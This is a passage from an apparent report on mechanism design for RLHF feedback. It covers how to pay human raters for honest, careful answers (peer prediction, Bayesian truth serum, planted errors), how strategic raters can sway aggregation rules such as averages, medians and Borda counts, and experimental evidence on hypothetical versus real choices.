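The questions selected by the reward model separated careful from careless raters somewhat better. The 11-point gap still amounts to less than one of the seven other pairs per rater. The experiment is evidence that golden questions help identify careful raters. Liu, Cai and colleagues also call it incentive compatible, and raters had good reason to believe the promise of a bonus, since Prolific lets researchers pay bonuses after a task. However, the paper doesn't report how many bonuses the researchers paid. Every group was promised one, so we can't tell whether the bonus made anyone more careful.

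### Paying for a match with another rater

Golden questions don't help much when nobody knows the answer, for example when the developer asks whether a reply sounds patronizing. Peer prediction, which Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser introduced in 2005, uses a second rater instead.

Suppose Alice and Bob read the same 100 replies. Both find 8 of them patronizing, Alice alone finds another 12 so, Bob alone finds a different 12 so, and neither objects to the remaining 68. The chance that Bob finds a reply patronizing is 8/20, or 40 percent, when Alice does and 12/80, or 15 percent, when she doesn't.

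The simplest rule, output agreement, pays Alice $1 when her answer matches Bob's. Suppose she finds a reply patronizing but thinks there is only a 40% chance that Bob will say the same. She then expects to earn 40 cents for telling the truth and 60 cents for lying.

Miller and colleagues treat Alice's answer as a forecast of Bob's. A "yes" from her counts as a forecast that he will say yes with probability 0.40, and a "no" counts as a forecast of 0.15. The developer then pays her by a proper scoring rule. The quadratic rule from the previous section gives these payments:

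| Alice's answer | Bob says yes | Bob says no |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | $0.64 | $0.84 |
| No | $0.28 | $0.98 |

If Alice finds the reply patronizing and Bob is honest, "yes" earns her 0.4 × $0.64 + 0.6 × $0.84 = $0.76 on average, and "no" earns $0.70. If she doesn't, "no" earns $0.87 and "yes" earns $0.81. The honest answer earns her more on average in both cases, although "yes" is the rarer answer.

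The rule works only if Alice can infer something about Bob's impression from her own. If she can't, giving the same answer every time does at least as well as answering honestly, as *Theorist Toolbox* (2026), a paper on AI-assisted economic theory, points out. The developer also has to know the 40 and 15 percent in advance.

A more serious problem is that honesty is only one of several equilibria, meaning situations in which no rater gains by changing only their own answers. If Bob says "no" to everything, Alice earns 98 cents a reply by doing the same and 84 cents by saying "yes". Both can then skip reading the replies and still earn more than two honest raters, who average 85 cents. Always saying "yes" is an equilibrium too, but it pays only 64 cents.

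### The Bayesian truth serum

Prelec (2004), in *A Bayesian truth serum for subjective data*, found a way to do without the developer's advance knowledge. Each rater gives an answer and also predicts how many of the others will give each answer. An answer then scores well if it turns out to be more common than raters predicted. For answer k, the score is

$$\log \frac{x_k}{y_k}$$

where x is the share of raters who gave the answer and y is the geometric average of the predicted shares. Raters earn a second score for accurate predictions.

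Suppose 40 of 100 raters find a reply patronizing. If they make the same forecasts as Alice, those 40 predict that 40 percent will say yes, while the other 60 predict 15 percent. The geometric average of these predictions is about 22 percent, so "yes" scores log(0.40/0.22), or about 0.59. "No" scores −0.21 because 60 percent of raters chose it, compared with an average prediction of about 74 percent. The minority answer earns more because it is more common than people expected.

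This works because people treat their own reaction as evidence about others. Someone who finds a reply patronizing expects more people to agree than the rest of the group would predict, and so expects "yes" to be surprisingly common. Prelec proves that honesty gives the highest expected score, even to people who think they are in the minority, provided that the others are honest. If everyone says "no" and predicts that everyone will, the answers score zero, because "no" is exactly as common as predicted.

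The proof relies on the strong assumption that each person's opinion works like an independent random draw, with odds that everyone agrees on. *Collective Revelation* illustrates this with a question about red or white wine. The model doesn't fit a person who likes a strange wine and knows that their taste isn't evidence of what other drinkers like. The method also requires a forecast with every judgement, which is a lot to ask of someone comparing hundreds of chatbot answers.

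### Unusual views and the pull of the majority

The central objection to paying raters for simple agreement is that they gain by reporting the majority view, as Alice does when she gets 60 cents for hiding her reaction. A reward model trained on their ratings would underestimate how many people find a reply patronizing.

Several rules correct for this by paying more for unlikely matches. *The Square Root Agreement Rule for Incentivizing Truthful Feedback on Online Platforms* (2015) makes the payment for a match inversely proportional to the square root of its probability. Alice and Bob both say yes 8 percent of the time and both say no 68 percent of the time, so a match on yes pays 1/√0.08 = $3.54 and a match on no pays 1/√0.68 = $1.21. If Alice finds a reply patronizing, she now earns an average of 0.4 × $3.54 = $1.41 by saying yes and 0.6 × $1.21 = $0.73 by saying no.

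The developer can estimate the probabilities from raters' own answers over many tasks. This also discourages raters from always saying "no", because a match is then certain and pays only $1, compared with an average of $1.11 for two honest raters.

Raters can still exploit the rule by basing their answers on the same superficial cue. If half the replies are longer than 200 words, and Alice and Bob say "yes" to exactly those, they always match. A match on "yes" and a match on "no" each have probability one half and pay $1.41, so Alice and Bob earn more by counting words than by judging tone. *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth* (2016) proves that a square-root rule and other peer-prediction rules have this weakness. A developer can make honesty the most profitable equilibrium by adding spot checks, but it then needs at least as many as it would under a simple rule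 that ignores other raters and rewards accuracy on the checked answers.

These rules also make honesty best only on average, and raters may care more about reaching the minimum score needed for their next job. *Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction* (Zhang, Pennock and colleagues, 2025) shows how this can give raters a reason to lie under a rule called peer truth serum, which pays for a match in inverse proportion to how common the answer is. If 20 percent of answers are "yes", a match on "yes" pays $5 and a match on "no" pays $1.25. A rater named Alice averages $1.25 per reply if she is honest and $1 if she always says "yes". But always saying "yes" earns her the $5 on 20 percent of replies, compared with 8 percent if she is honest, so she would lie if she needed the top payment.

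Zhang and colleagues therefore ask for a stronger guarantee. For every amount t, honesty must give at least as high a chance of scoring t or more as any other strategy:

$$\Pr(S_{\text{honest}} \ge t) \ge \Pr(S_{\text{other}} \ge t)$$

Anyone who prefers a higher score then has reason to be honest, whatever their attitude to risk and whatever the pass mark. A developer can get this guarantee from any truthful rule with bounded scores by paying raters in chances to win a prize, as the binarized scoring rule does. But luck then hides much of the difference between careful and careless raters.

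Their alternative, enforced agreement, fixes in advance how many times each answer will count. Suppose the developer requires two "yes" and eight "no" answers in every ten. If Alice marks all ten "no", the developer changes two of them at random to "yes" before comparing her answers with Bob's. A random "yes" matches Bob's answer 20 percent of the time, while a "yes" that reflects her real impression matches 40 percent of the time. Alice gains nothing by hiding her "yes" impressions, because the developer would then insert two "yes" answers at random. In their tests with two possible answers, scores under this rule usually responded to effort more clearly than scores under other rules with the same guarantee, even when the enforced split was simply equal. With three or more answers, the rule loses the stronger guarantee.

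Raters may be less tempted to give the majority answer when they compare replies than when they label them. "No" is a safe guess for Alice because most replies aren't patronizing, but if she ranks several replies by quality, she has no safe guess before reading them. Chen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Information Elicitation by Ordinal Agreement*, use this to design a simple rule that pays raters for every pair of items they put in the same order as another rater. They prove that honest ranking meets the stronger guarantee. To stop raters from agreeing on a fixed ranking in advance, they suggest shuffling and rephrasing the responses for each rater; shuffling alone wouldn't hide which response is longest.

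Their proof assumes that the items have a true order, which each rater sees with some error. That is reasonable when raters judge which summary is more accurate, but not when they report personal taste. Suppose a rater likes casual replies and knows that 70 percent of raters prefer formal ones. Even with shuffling, an honest answer matches a random colleague's 30 percent of the time, while a false one matches 70 percent. Chen and colleagues did test their rule on data about people's favorite sushi, where tastes plainly differ, as well as on simulated rankings. Its scores tracked the quality of the rankings better than those of the rules they compared it with. But they calculated the payments from existing data, so nobody could change their answers in response.

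The objection therefore holds for known differences in taste, but is much weaker for judgements of a quality that raters perceive in common. For taste, *How Humans Help LLMs* offers the more promising reply, which is to compare raters with themselves. A developer could repeat some questions and check whether each rater answers them the same way. A careful rater with a firm preference for casual replies would choose the same way twice, while someone choosing at random between two replies would do so half the time. A rater who is careful on 60 percent of questions and guesses on the rest would match on 68 percent of repeats. Unlike a comparison with an expert, this doesn't penalize raters whose tastes differ from the expert's. But raters who always choose the longer answer are perfectly consistent too, so the developer would still need other checks.

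No scheme yet deals with all of these problems for comparisons of chatbot answers. Manyika, Wooldridge and Gan, in *Mechanism Design for Alignment via Human Feedback* (2025), name three properties that such a scheme should have: uninformed equilibrium incompatibility, ω-Bayes–Nash incentive compatibility and effort competitiveness. As the names suggest, these roughly mean that raters shouldn't be able to settle on answering without information, that each rater should do best by being honest when the others are honest, and that the scheme should reward effort. They propose a framework called Acyclic Peer Agreement, which they "hope to prove" can satisfy all three.

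### What happened when researchers paid raters this way

In the best-known comparison, *Designing incentives for inexpert raters* (2011), Shaw, Horton and Chen hired workers in an online labor market to analyze content and tried a range of social and financial incentives. Their slides, *Designing Incentives for Inexpert Human Raters*, list 14, including a personal appeal with a photo, bets on one's own accuracy, penalties for disagreement and the Bayesian truth serum. According to Boing Boing's *Social incentives vs economic incentives in crowdsourced work* (2011), the social incentives had no measurable effect, while the truth serum and the penalty for disagreement worked best.

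The mathematics of the truth serum may not explain this result. *When Thinking Pays Off* (Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues, 2026) instead summarizes it as workers judging more accurately when the researchers combined payment with a prompt to consider what their peers would answer. Such a prompt may improve answers simply by making people reconsider them.

Other experiments also favor these rules. In *Creating Truth-Telling Incentives with the Bayesian Truth Serum*, participants said which brand names and scientific terms they recognized, and a third of the items didn't exist. Participants whose pay depended on their truth-serum scores claimed to recognize fewer of the fakes. *Incentives to Counter Bias in Human Computation* reports experiments in which peer truth serum raised accuracy by up to 80 percent and corrected biases that workers shared, which adding more workers wouldn't remove.

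These experiments need questions with known answers to measure success, so they can show that a rule discourages false claims and careless work, but not that it protects raters whose honest taste is in the minority. The recent work on feedback for language models doesn't test this either. The 90 Prolific raters could earn a bonus for answering golden questions, not for agreeing with each other, and Chen and colleagues paid no raters. A developer who adopted peer prediction for chatbot comparisons today would rely on theory and on experiments with quite different tasks.

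### Raters who check an AI's labels

Many raters now accept or correct a label that an AI has proposed. This makes every problem above worse, because two raters who accept every label will always agree, with almost no effort.

Paying for accuracy fails too, as Yin, Su and Li (2026) show in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*. Suppose that carefully checking a label takes effort that a rater values at 5 cents, and that the AI is wrong once in 100 labels. Careful checking then raises the rater's accuracy by at most one percentage point, so the company has to pay at least $5 per correct label to make it worthwhile. If the AI improves to one error in 1,000, the minimum rises to $50. Yin and colleagues prove that more elaborate payment rules can slow this growth but not stop it, as long as pay depends only on accuracy in ordinary work. Their result also covers random spot checks and payments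 for agreement.

Their remedy is to plant errors in the AI's labels. If the company does this on 5 percent of tasks and pays $1 for each correction, careful checking earns the rater an average of 5 cents per label, however accurate the AI is. A slightly larger bonus makes checking worth the effort. The planted errors must resemble real ones, so the company may want to reuse the AI's past mistakes. In computer experiments with survey and protein data, a design based on this idea reached the same statistical precision for roughly 70 to 80 percent less money. But Yin and colleagues assumed a formula for how effort responds to pay, and real raters may respond differently.

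Holstein and colleagues studied real people and found that a poorly designed bonus can backfire. They gave 180 Prolific participants five minutes to classify distorted images. Participants saw an AI's suggestion and its confidence, and could accept the suggestion or classify the image themselves. One group earned 6p for every correct answer. A second group earned 3p, plus another 3p if they chose to classify the image themselves and got it right. Many in the second group collected the bonus by choosing to classify the image themselves and then entering the AI's answer. This pattern appeared in 45 percent of the second group's answers, compared with 17 percent of the first group's, and the second group's overall accuracy was slightly lower.

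A third group could earn a larger bonus of 6p, but only on images where the AI's confidence was low. On images that people usually classify better than the AI, the third group's accuracy was 57.3 percent, compared with 49.9 percent in the first group. Overall accuracy rose only from 64.3 to 65.3 percent, and participants got through fewer images. The targeted bonus also gives raters no extra reward for noticing mistakes the AI makes with high confidence.

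## Raters who answer strategically to change the model

Raters who care how the model turns out have a reason to push it in a particular direction, unlike raters who care only about their pay. Suppose a developer averages three raters' answers about how formal a chatbot should be, on a scale from 0 to 1, and the raters want 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6. If all three are honest, the result is 0.5. If the third reports 0.9 instead, the average is (0.4 + 0.5 + 0.9)/3 = 0.6, which is what that rater wanted.

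If the developer takes the median instead, the third rater gains nothing by lying, because the middle answer of 0.4, 0.5 and 0.9 is still 0.5. The third rater could move the median only by reporting less than 0.5, which would take the chatbot further from what they want.

### Averages and medians

A rule is strategyproof if nobody can get a result they prefer by misreporting. The median is strategyproof when preferences are single-peaked, meaning each person has one ideal level and likes the result less the further it moves from that level in either direction. A rater who wants a chatbot to be either very formal or very casual, but nothing in between, doesn't have single-peaked preferences. If the other two raters report 0.1 and 0.5, this rater gets 0.5 by honestly reporting 1 and 0.1 by reporting 0, and may well prefer 0.1.

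*Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with ratings from 0 to 10. One rater thinks a response deserves a 3 and expects two others to give it a 6. Reporting 0 instead of 3 would lower the average from 5 to 4, but the median would be 6 either way. Using the median therefore removes this rater's reason to exaggerate, but it also means that the honest rating of 3 has no effect on the result.

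Raters can get stuck at a bad result even under the median. If all three report 0.9, none of them can change the median alone, although all three would prefer 0.6. Rollmann's *Voting over Resource Allocation* points out that the median has many such equilibria, whereas averaging has only one. In the chatbot example, averaging leads the raters to report 0, 0.5 and 1, and the exaggerations happen to cancel out. *Mean versus Median Voting in Multi-Dimensional Budget Allocation Problems* (Puppe and Rollmann, 2021) reports a laboratory experiment on dividing a budget, in which people voted for extremes under averaging when that strategy was easy to spot. Results under a version of the median were mixed.

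The median also fails if one person can answer several times. If the third rater opens two more accounts and reports 0.6 from each, the five answers are 0.4, 0.5, 0.6, 0.6 and 0.6, and the median rises from 0.5 to 0.6. This matters for any feedback a developer collects online, including votes for public chatbot rankings.

### How comparisons add up

Most raters compare responses instead of naming a level. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proves that a reward model trained on many people's comparisons ranks responses by the Borda count, a voting rule that scores each response by the share of its comparisons it wins. The proof assumes plenty of data and that every pair is equally likely to be compared.

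To see how raters can exploit this, take an example that Conitzer and colleagues use to show that voting rules disagree. Here 23 raters rank three responses:

| Raters | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | A | B | C |
| 4 | A | C | B |
| 9 | B | C | A |
| 4 | C | A | B |
| 2 | C | B | A |

If everyone compares every pair honestly, C wins 25 comparisons, B wins 24 and A wins 20. The nine raters who like B best can help B win by claiming to prefer A to C. If two of them do so, C drops to 23 wins and B comes first. If all nine do so, A comes first with 29 wins, and they end up with the response they like least. To benefit from lying, a rater therefore needs a good idea of what the others will do.

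The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem explains why almost no vote-counting rule avoids this problem. If at least three options can win, people may rank them in any order, and the rule doesn't involve chance, then the only strategyproof rule is to let one particular person decide. The theorem doesn't apply to the median because single-peaked preferences rule out some rankings. For example, someone who wants a formality of 0.4 can't prefer 0.6 to 0.5.

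People may not exploit such rules as often as they could. *(When and how) do voters try to manipulate?* (Kube and Puppe, 2009) reports laboratory elections using the Borda count, with surprisingly little manipulation even among voters who knew the others' preferences. Manipulation rose significantly when voters also learned how the others had actually voted. Raters seldom see each other's comparisons, which should make strategic answers harder. Conitzer and colleagues agree that ignorance can reduce manipulation, but compare relying on it to relying on secrecy for computer security.

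### One strategic rater in RLHF

*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) applies this theory to training a model. Each of k raters compares n pairs of responses that the developer fixed in advance. As in the personalized reward models described earlier, each rater's reward is a weighted sum, here of known features such as humor or caution. An honest rater chooses with the Bradley–Terry probabilities given by their true weights, while a strategic rater chooses as if their weights were different. The developer sees only the choices and wants the model with the highest average reward across raters.

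A training method is strategyproof if every rater i does at least as well by being honest:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[J_i(\text{model trained on } D_i^*, D_{-i})\big] \ \ge\ \mathbb{E}\big[J_i(\text{model trained on } \tilde{D}_i, D_{-i})\big]$$

Here J is the value of the finished model to rater i, judged by that rater's true weights. D* is the rater's honest choices, D̃ is the rater's choices based on false weights, and D₋ᵢ is everyone else's choices. The condition must hold for any false weights and any choices by the other raters. Under a weaker version, ε-strategyproofness, a rater can gain at most ε by lying.

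Kleine Buening and colleagues show with small examples that two existing methods fail this test. In one example, a rater who cares only about humor and another who cares only about caution judge two responses:

| Response | Humor | Caution |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| B | 0.75 | 0 |

If the raters answer honestly, A has a total reward of 1 and B has 0.75, so the developer picks A. If the first rater instead answers as if they disliked caution as much as they like humor, A appears to be worth 0.5 − 0.5 = 0 to them, A's total reward falls to 0.5, and the developer picks B. The first rater's reward rises from 0.5 to 0.75, while the second's falls from 0.5 to zero.

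One liar among many can do far more damage than this. In an example adapted from the paper, ten raters care slightly about accuracy, with a weight of 0.1 each, and an eleventh cares only about humor, with a weight of 1. Response A scores 1 for accuracy. Response B scores 0.01 for humor and 1 for emojis, which nobody cares about. The eleventh rater pretends to care about emojis with a weight of 1.1, which outweighs the other ten raters combined. The developer picks B, and the true total reward falls from 1 to 0.01.

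In comparison data, raters with stronger weights choose more consistently. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a rater with a weight of 0.1 picks the more accurate response only about 52 percent of the time, while the liar picks the one with emojis 75 percent of the time. The example therefore works only if the honest raters are close to indifferent, and the developer could prevent the manipulation by scaling everyone's weights to the same overall size. The two methods that Kleine Buening and colleagues criticize are also designed for raters with diverse preferences, unlike ordinary RLHF, which pools all the comparisons.

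### The cost of ruling out lies

Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that, without further assumptions, any strategyproof method will in some cases achieve at most 1/k of the best possible total reward, where k is the number of raters. Their proof treats responses as candidates in an election and applies the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem. Suppose each of ten raters has a different favorite response, worth 1 to them and nothing to anyone else, and all ten have the same second choice, worth 0.99 to each. The second choice gives a total reward of 9.9, but a rule that lets one rater decide gives a total of 1, even if that rater is chosen at random.

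"Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback" proves that, in the worst case, any method that gives raters no reason to misreport their preferences "must perform k-times worse than the optimal policy", where k is the number of raters. The loss can be much smaller in other cases. If all ten raters have the same favorite policy, for example, letting one of them choose gives the optimal policy.

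Payments can avoid the loss. Under the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves rule, which *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* mentions alongside strategyproof RLHF, each person pays for the loss their participation causes everyone else. In the humor example, with rewards in dollars, the first rater's lie costs the second rater 50 cents, so the first rater would pay 50 cents to gain 25. But a developer would have to charge its raters for their influence or deduct the charge from their wages, and Kleine Buening and colleagues think payment schemes are often impractical.

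### The pessimistic median

Their own method needs no payments, but it assumes that the developer can set the model's average level of each feature independently of the others. The best model for any set of weights then has as much as possible of every feature with a positive weight and as little as possible of every feature with a negative one. The developer takes the median of the raters' weights for each feature and builds the best model for those medians. A rater who likes humor can't gain by exaggerating, because if the median weight on humor is positive, the model already has as much humor as possible, and if it is negative, a more extreme positive report doesn't move the median.

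This would be exactly strategyproof if the developer knew the weights that raters wanted to report, but it has to estimate them from noisy comparisons. For each rater, it finds the weights that best explain the choices, along with a margin of error. It then considers every set of medians that these margins allow, judges each possible model by the medians under which that model does worst, and picks the model with the best worst case. An estimation error can still turn a positive median into a negative one, which leaves some room for lying to pay. With probability at least 1 − δ, the gain is limited to

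$$C \, \kappa_i \sqrt{\frac{d + \log(k/\delta)}{n}}$$

where C is a constant, d is the number of features and n is the number of comparisons per rater. Four times as many comparisons halve the limit. The factor κ is larger when a rater's comparisons cover less of what the model might do. Covering only good behavior isn't enough, because a lie may push the model toward behavior that nobody would otherwise have considered.

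If raters are honest, the average reward falls short of the best possible by at most an amount that grows roughly like

$$\sqrt{\frac{d}{k}} + k\sqrt{\frac{d}{n}}$$

Adding raters shrinks the first term but increases the second. If the developer goes from 10 raters to 100, each rater has to make 100 times as many comparisons to keep the second term the same. That would be a lot to ask of paid raters, and users who only occasionally rate a chatbot answer would never make that many.

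The first term also relies on raters' weights being spread fairly evenly around their average, because the proof treats the median of many raters as close to the average. Suppose 75 of 100 raters would like a little more humor, with a weight of 1, and 25 strongly dislike it, with a weight of −4. The average is −0.25, so the model with the highest total reward has as little humor as possible. But the median is 1, so the developer adds as much humor as possible. Recruiting more raters in the same proportions would not change this result.

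Developers also can't always adjust features independently. *Aggregation*, a chapter of an online Stanford textbook, notes that a highly helpful response may necessarily carry some risk of harm. A developer who can't maximize helpfulness without accepting that risk doesn't meet the guarantee's assumption.

### Letting chance decide

Ordinary RLHF may be less open to manipulation than these examples suggest. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) studies a model that chooses between two responses at random, with probabilities that depend on their scores. It proves that a model trained on pooled comparisons has the same average effect as one that picks a random rater for each request and follows that rater's choice. Voting for a response then has no effect except to make that response more likely, so each rater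 does best by voting for what they prefer.

The result holds when honest raters always pick the response they prefer. A rater who is torn and would honestly pick A only 60 percent of the time can gain by picking it every time. A developer could hardly tell this mild exaggeration from a firm preference.

This is compatible with the finding that RLHF gives raters a reason to lie, because the two results assume different uses of the scores. Siththaranjan and colleagues consider a developer who looks for the single highest-scoring response, so a few false comparisons can change which response wins. A model that picks answers at random in proportion to their support does not select a single winner that raters could change. Actual RLHF falls between these cases, because its penalty for drifting from the original model limits how far training can push the model toward high-scoring responses.

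Like the lottery among ten raters, the random rule can miss a compromise that almost everyone likes. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that the loss has no upper limit in the worst case, which arises when a few people care intensely and a large majority leans slightly the other way. But the loss was limited in four sets of real choices, about kidney allocation, food donations, self-driving car dilemmas and chatbot responses. The researchers calculated these losses from past choices, so nobody could have changed an answer in response to the rule.

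### Weighting raters by their record

A developer that can check answers later can also give more influence to raters who turn out to be right. In the method that Hao and Duan proposed in *Online Learning from Strategic Human Feedback in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2024), raters report the probability that one response is better than another. The developer averages the reports using a weight for each rater, later learns which response was in fact better, and updates each weight:

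$$w_{\text{new}} = w_{\text{old}} \times (1 - \alpha \times \text{average squared error})$$

All weights start at 1, and α sets how fast they fall. A rater who wants to keep as much weight as possible should report their true belief, for the same reason as under the quadratic scoring rule. A cruder update, such as one that gives full weight for any error up to 0.2 and less weight for larger errors, can reward exaggeration, as a badly chosen payment rule can.

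The developer doesn't know in advance who the best rater is. Hao and Duan measure the cost of finding out as regret, the extra squared error compared with following the best rater from the start. Over T rounds with N raters, the average regret per round is at most

$$3\sqrt{\frac{\ln N}{2T}}$$

With 50 raters, this is about 0.19 after 500 rounds, which is weak, since always guessing 0.5 gives a squared error of 0.25. If the developer updates the weights once a week, one of the schedules Hao and Duan mention, 500 rounds take almost ten years. Learning can be faster than guaranteed. In a simulation with five raters, the best one had more than 90 percent of the total weight after 500 rounds.

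The method needs true answers to check raters' reports against. In the 2024 version, these come from customers' experience of the finished model, which may reflect only what most customers like. The follow-up, *Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing* (2026), focuses on questions with a factual answer, such as whether a road was congested, which road sensors can later confirm. Occasional errors in the check do little harm. If it is wrong 5 percent of the time, a rater who believes the probability is 0.9 does best to report 0.86. Hao and Duan also fine-tuned GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, to judge whether radio channels were busy. They took the reports from an existing dataset, so the test didn't measure how people respond to the weights.

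The theory also assumes that raters want weight for its own sake, or for the pay that comes with it. If they want to change the model, they can build up a good record on questions they don't care about, then use the weight it earns them to influence one they do. In the last round, they have no future weight to lose by answering dishonestly. The 2024 paper found that even the median didn't keep raters truthful, because each of its raters wanted the developer to pick their own answer. The three people setting the chatbot's formality only wanted the result to be close to their ideal, so the median kept them honest. A developer therefore needs to know what raters want before it can tell which rule will keep them honest.

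### One rater among many

The more raters there are, the less anyone gains by lying. Suppose a rater wants a formality of 0.6 and everyone else's answers average 0.5. Being 0.1 away from the ideal costs this rater $10, so each hundredth is worth $1. If the rater reports x, the average of all n answers is

$$0.5 + \frac{x - 0.5}{n}$$

An honest report of 0.6 moves the average by 0.1/n, and a report of 1 moves it by 0.5/n. The rater's gains, compared with reporting 0.5, are as follows:

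| Number of raters | Honest report (0.6) | Exaggerated report (1.0) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | $1.00 | $5.00 |
| 100 | 10 cents | 50 cents |
| 1,000 | 1 cent | 5 cents |
| 10,000 | 0.1 cents | 0.5 cents |

The gain from lying and the gain from working out what to say both shrink in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of raters. Suppose a rater needs a minute to decide whether they want more formality or less. At $15 an hour, that minute costs 25 cents. Thinking is worth the time for a rater who will report honestly only if there are fewer than 40 raters, but for one who will exaggerate, it is worth the time with up to 200. With between 40 and 200 raters, only those who plan to exaggerate have a selfish reason to think carefully.

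With 10,000 raters, no single rater has much to gain from exaggerating or from thinking carefully. A rater who already knows what they want can still exaggerate without extra effort, but a slight dislike of lying is enough to stop them. Switching to the median would remove the incentive to exaggerate but wouldn't give raters more reason to think about their answers. Experiments described later in this report measure how people respond when their choices count for less.

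A rater's influence depends on how many people rate the same kind of output, which may be fewer than the company employs. If a company has 10,000 raters but only three of them compare poems in Welsh, each of the three may strongly influence how the model writes Welsh poetry. Raters can also gain influence by acting together. If 100 out of 1,000 agree to report 1 instead of 0.5, they move the average by 0.05, as much as one rater among ten could by making the same change.

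Raters who care about other users have a larger stake. If a million people will use the chatbot and a rater values a small improvement at a tenth of a cent per user, the whole improvement is worth $1,000 to them. Even one-thousandth of the influence is worth $1, enough to justify four minutes of thought. It is also enough to tempt a rater to exaggerate if they are convinced that everyone would be better off with a more formal chatbot.

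### Unsure raters and unknown rules

These theorems describe raters who know what they want and how the developer will use their answers, but many raters know neither. Someone comparing two chatbot answers usually doesn't know how many others are rating, whether the developer averages their scores, or which features the reward model will pick up. They may try to push the model in one direction and end up pushing it in another, like the nine raters who helped their least favorite response win.

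Telling raters more about the model and how their answers are used could make them both more careful and more strategic. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (2025) recommends showing raters what the current model can do, because their beliefs about its abilities affect which behavior they prefer. Repeating this during training may also show them how their preferences influence the model. That would make their answers feel more consequential, but *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) warns that raters become strategic once they understand how the developer combines their answers. A developer that explains this would be wise to use a rule that is hard to exploit even when raters know it.

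Explanations help less when a rater has no settled preference to report. Conitzer and colleagues cite a study in which people became indecisive when asked for moral judgements about allocating kidneys. They ask whether such answers reflect a "true" value, and whether trying to correct them might remove something important. The definition of strategyproofness doesn't address this, because it assumes that each rater has a true preference. A strategyproof rule gives a rater no reason to misreport today's view, but if they would choose differently tomorrow, the developer still has to decide which answer to use.

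## Experiments comparing hypothetical and real choices

People may also choose differently when their choice is hypothetical than when it will be carried out. This difference is called hypothetical bias, and researchers measure it by asking the same question under both conditions. They have found large differences for some kinds of choice and none for others, and the direction also varies.

### Gambles

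The best-known evidence on risk comes from Holt and Laury (2002), in *Risk Aversion and Incentive Effects*. They gave 212 people, mostly students, ten choices between a safe gamble that pays $2.00 or $1.60 and a risky one that pays $3.85 or $0.10. The chance of the higher amount is 10 percent in row 1 and rises by ten points in each row. Some of the rows look like this:

| Row | Chance of higher amount | Safe gamble, average | Risky gamble, average |
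|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | $1.64 | $0.48 |
| 4 | 40% | $1.76 | $1.60 |
| 5 | 50% | $1.80 | $1.98 |
| 6 | 60% | $1.84 | $2.35 |
| 9 | 90% | $1.96 | $3.48 |
| 10 | 100% | $2.00 | $3.85 |

Someone who cares only about average winnings takes the safe gamble in the first four rows and the risky one after that. A cautious person stays with the safe gamble for longer, so the number of safe choices measures risk aversion.

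Holt and Laury drew one row at random and paid it out. Many subjects then faced the same list with payoffs 20, 50 or 90 times as large, first as an imaginary exercise and then for cash. These are the average numbers of safe choices for people who did both:

| Size of large payoffs | People | Small, real | Large, imaginary | Large, real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 times | 93 | 5.0 | 4.8 | 5.8 |
| 50 times | 19 | 5.3 | 5.1 | 6.8 |
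| 90 times | 18 | 5.3 | 5.3 | 7.2 |

Raising hypothetical payoffs made almost no difference to people's choices, while raising real payoffs made people much more cautious. At 90 times the original payoffs, the safe gamble paid $180 or $144 and the risky one paid $346.50 or $9. Six of the 18 people offered these payoffs took the safe gamble in each of the first nine rows. In row 9, they gave up $136 in expected winnings to avoid a 10 percent chance of getting only $9.

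An agent fitted to the average hypothetical choice at this scale would start taking the risky gamble at about row 6, where there is a 40 percent chance of getting only $9. People choosing for real money waited until about row 8, where that chance is 20 percent. This supports the worry that an assistant calibrated on hypothetical gambles will take too much risk. But Clatterbuck and colleagues overstate such evidence with the heading "Hypothetical choices don't predict actual choices". Of the 93 people who faced the 20-fold payoffs both ways, 44 were more cautious for real money, 42 made the same number of safe choices and 7 were less cautious. A developer who corrected for the average gap by making every user's agent more cautious would therefore make the wrong correction for about half of them.

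Everyone who chose for large amounts of cash had already worked through the list at least once. In a comment of the same title, Harrison, Johnson and colleagues (2005) objected that practice with the list could itself make people more cautious. They had 123 students choose with the original payoffs and then with payoffs ten times as large, all for real money, while another 55 saw only the larger payoffs. They summarized caution as a coefficient that is zero for someone who cares only about the average:

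| Real payoffs | Coefficient | Implied value of a coin flip for $10 or nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.37 | $3.33 |
| Ten times, seen alone | 0.57 | $2.00 |
| Ten times, seen second | 0.74 | $0.70 |

Larger payoffs alone raised the coefficient by 0.20, just over half the 0.37 increase among students who had seen the smaller payoffs first. But Harrison and colleagues didn't test imaginary payoffs, so they couldn't tell whether order also explained the gap between imaginary and real choices.

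Holt and Laury replied in the same journal issue with new data from 216 students, 168 of whom saw the list only once, in one version. With the original payoffs of a few dollars, students made an average of 5.7 safe choices for real money and 5.6 for imaginary money. With payoffs 20 times as large, the averages were 6.7 and 5.7. Order therefore does not explain the gap of one safe choice, which appears only when the amounts are large.

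### Later studies with smaller stakes

Several later studies found little or no hypothetical bias. In one preregistered online experiment, 821 customers of a German bank, 244 professional investors and 415 students completed four standard risk tasks, including Holt and Laury's list. Half of the participants received only a fixed fee, while the others were also paid the outcome of one randomly drawn task. Average choices under the two payment schemes differed significantly in only 2 of 12 comparisons. Both differences were on Holt and Laury's list, where students and professional investors were more cautious for real money by about a quarter of a standard deviation. Participants who were paid for an outcome didn't spend longer on their choices or answer more consistently.

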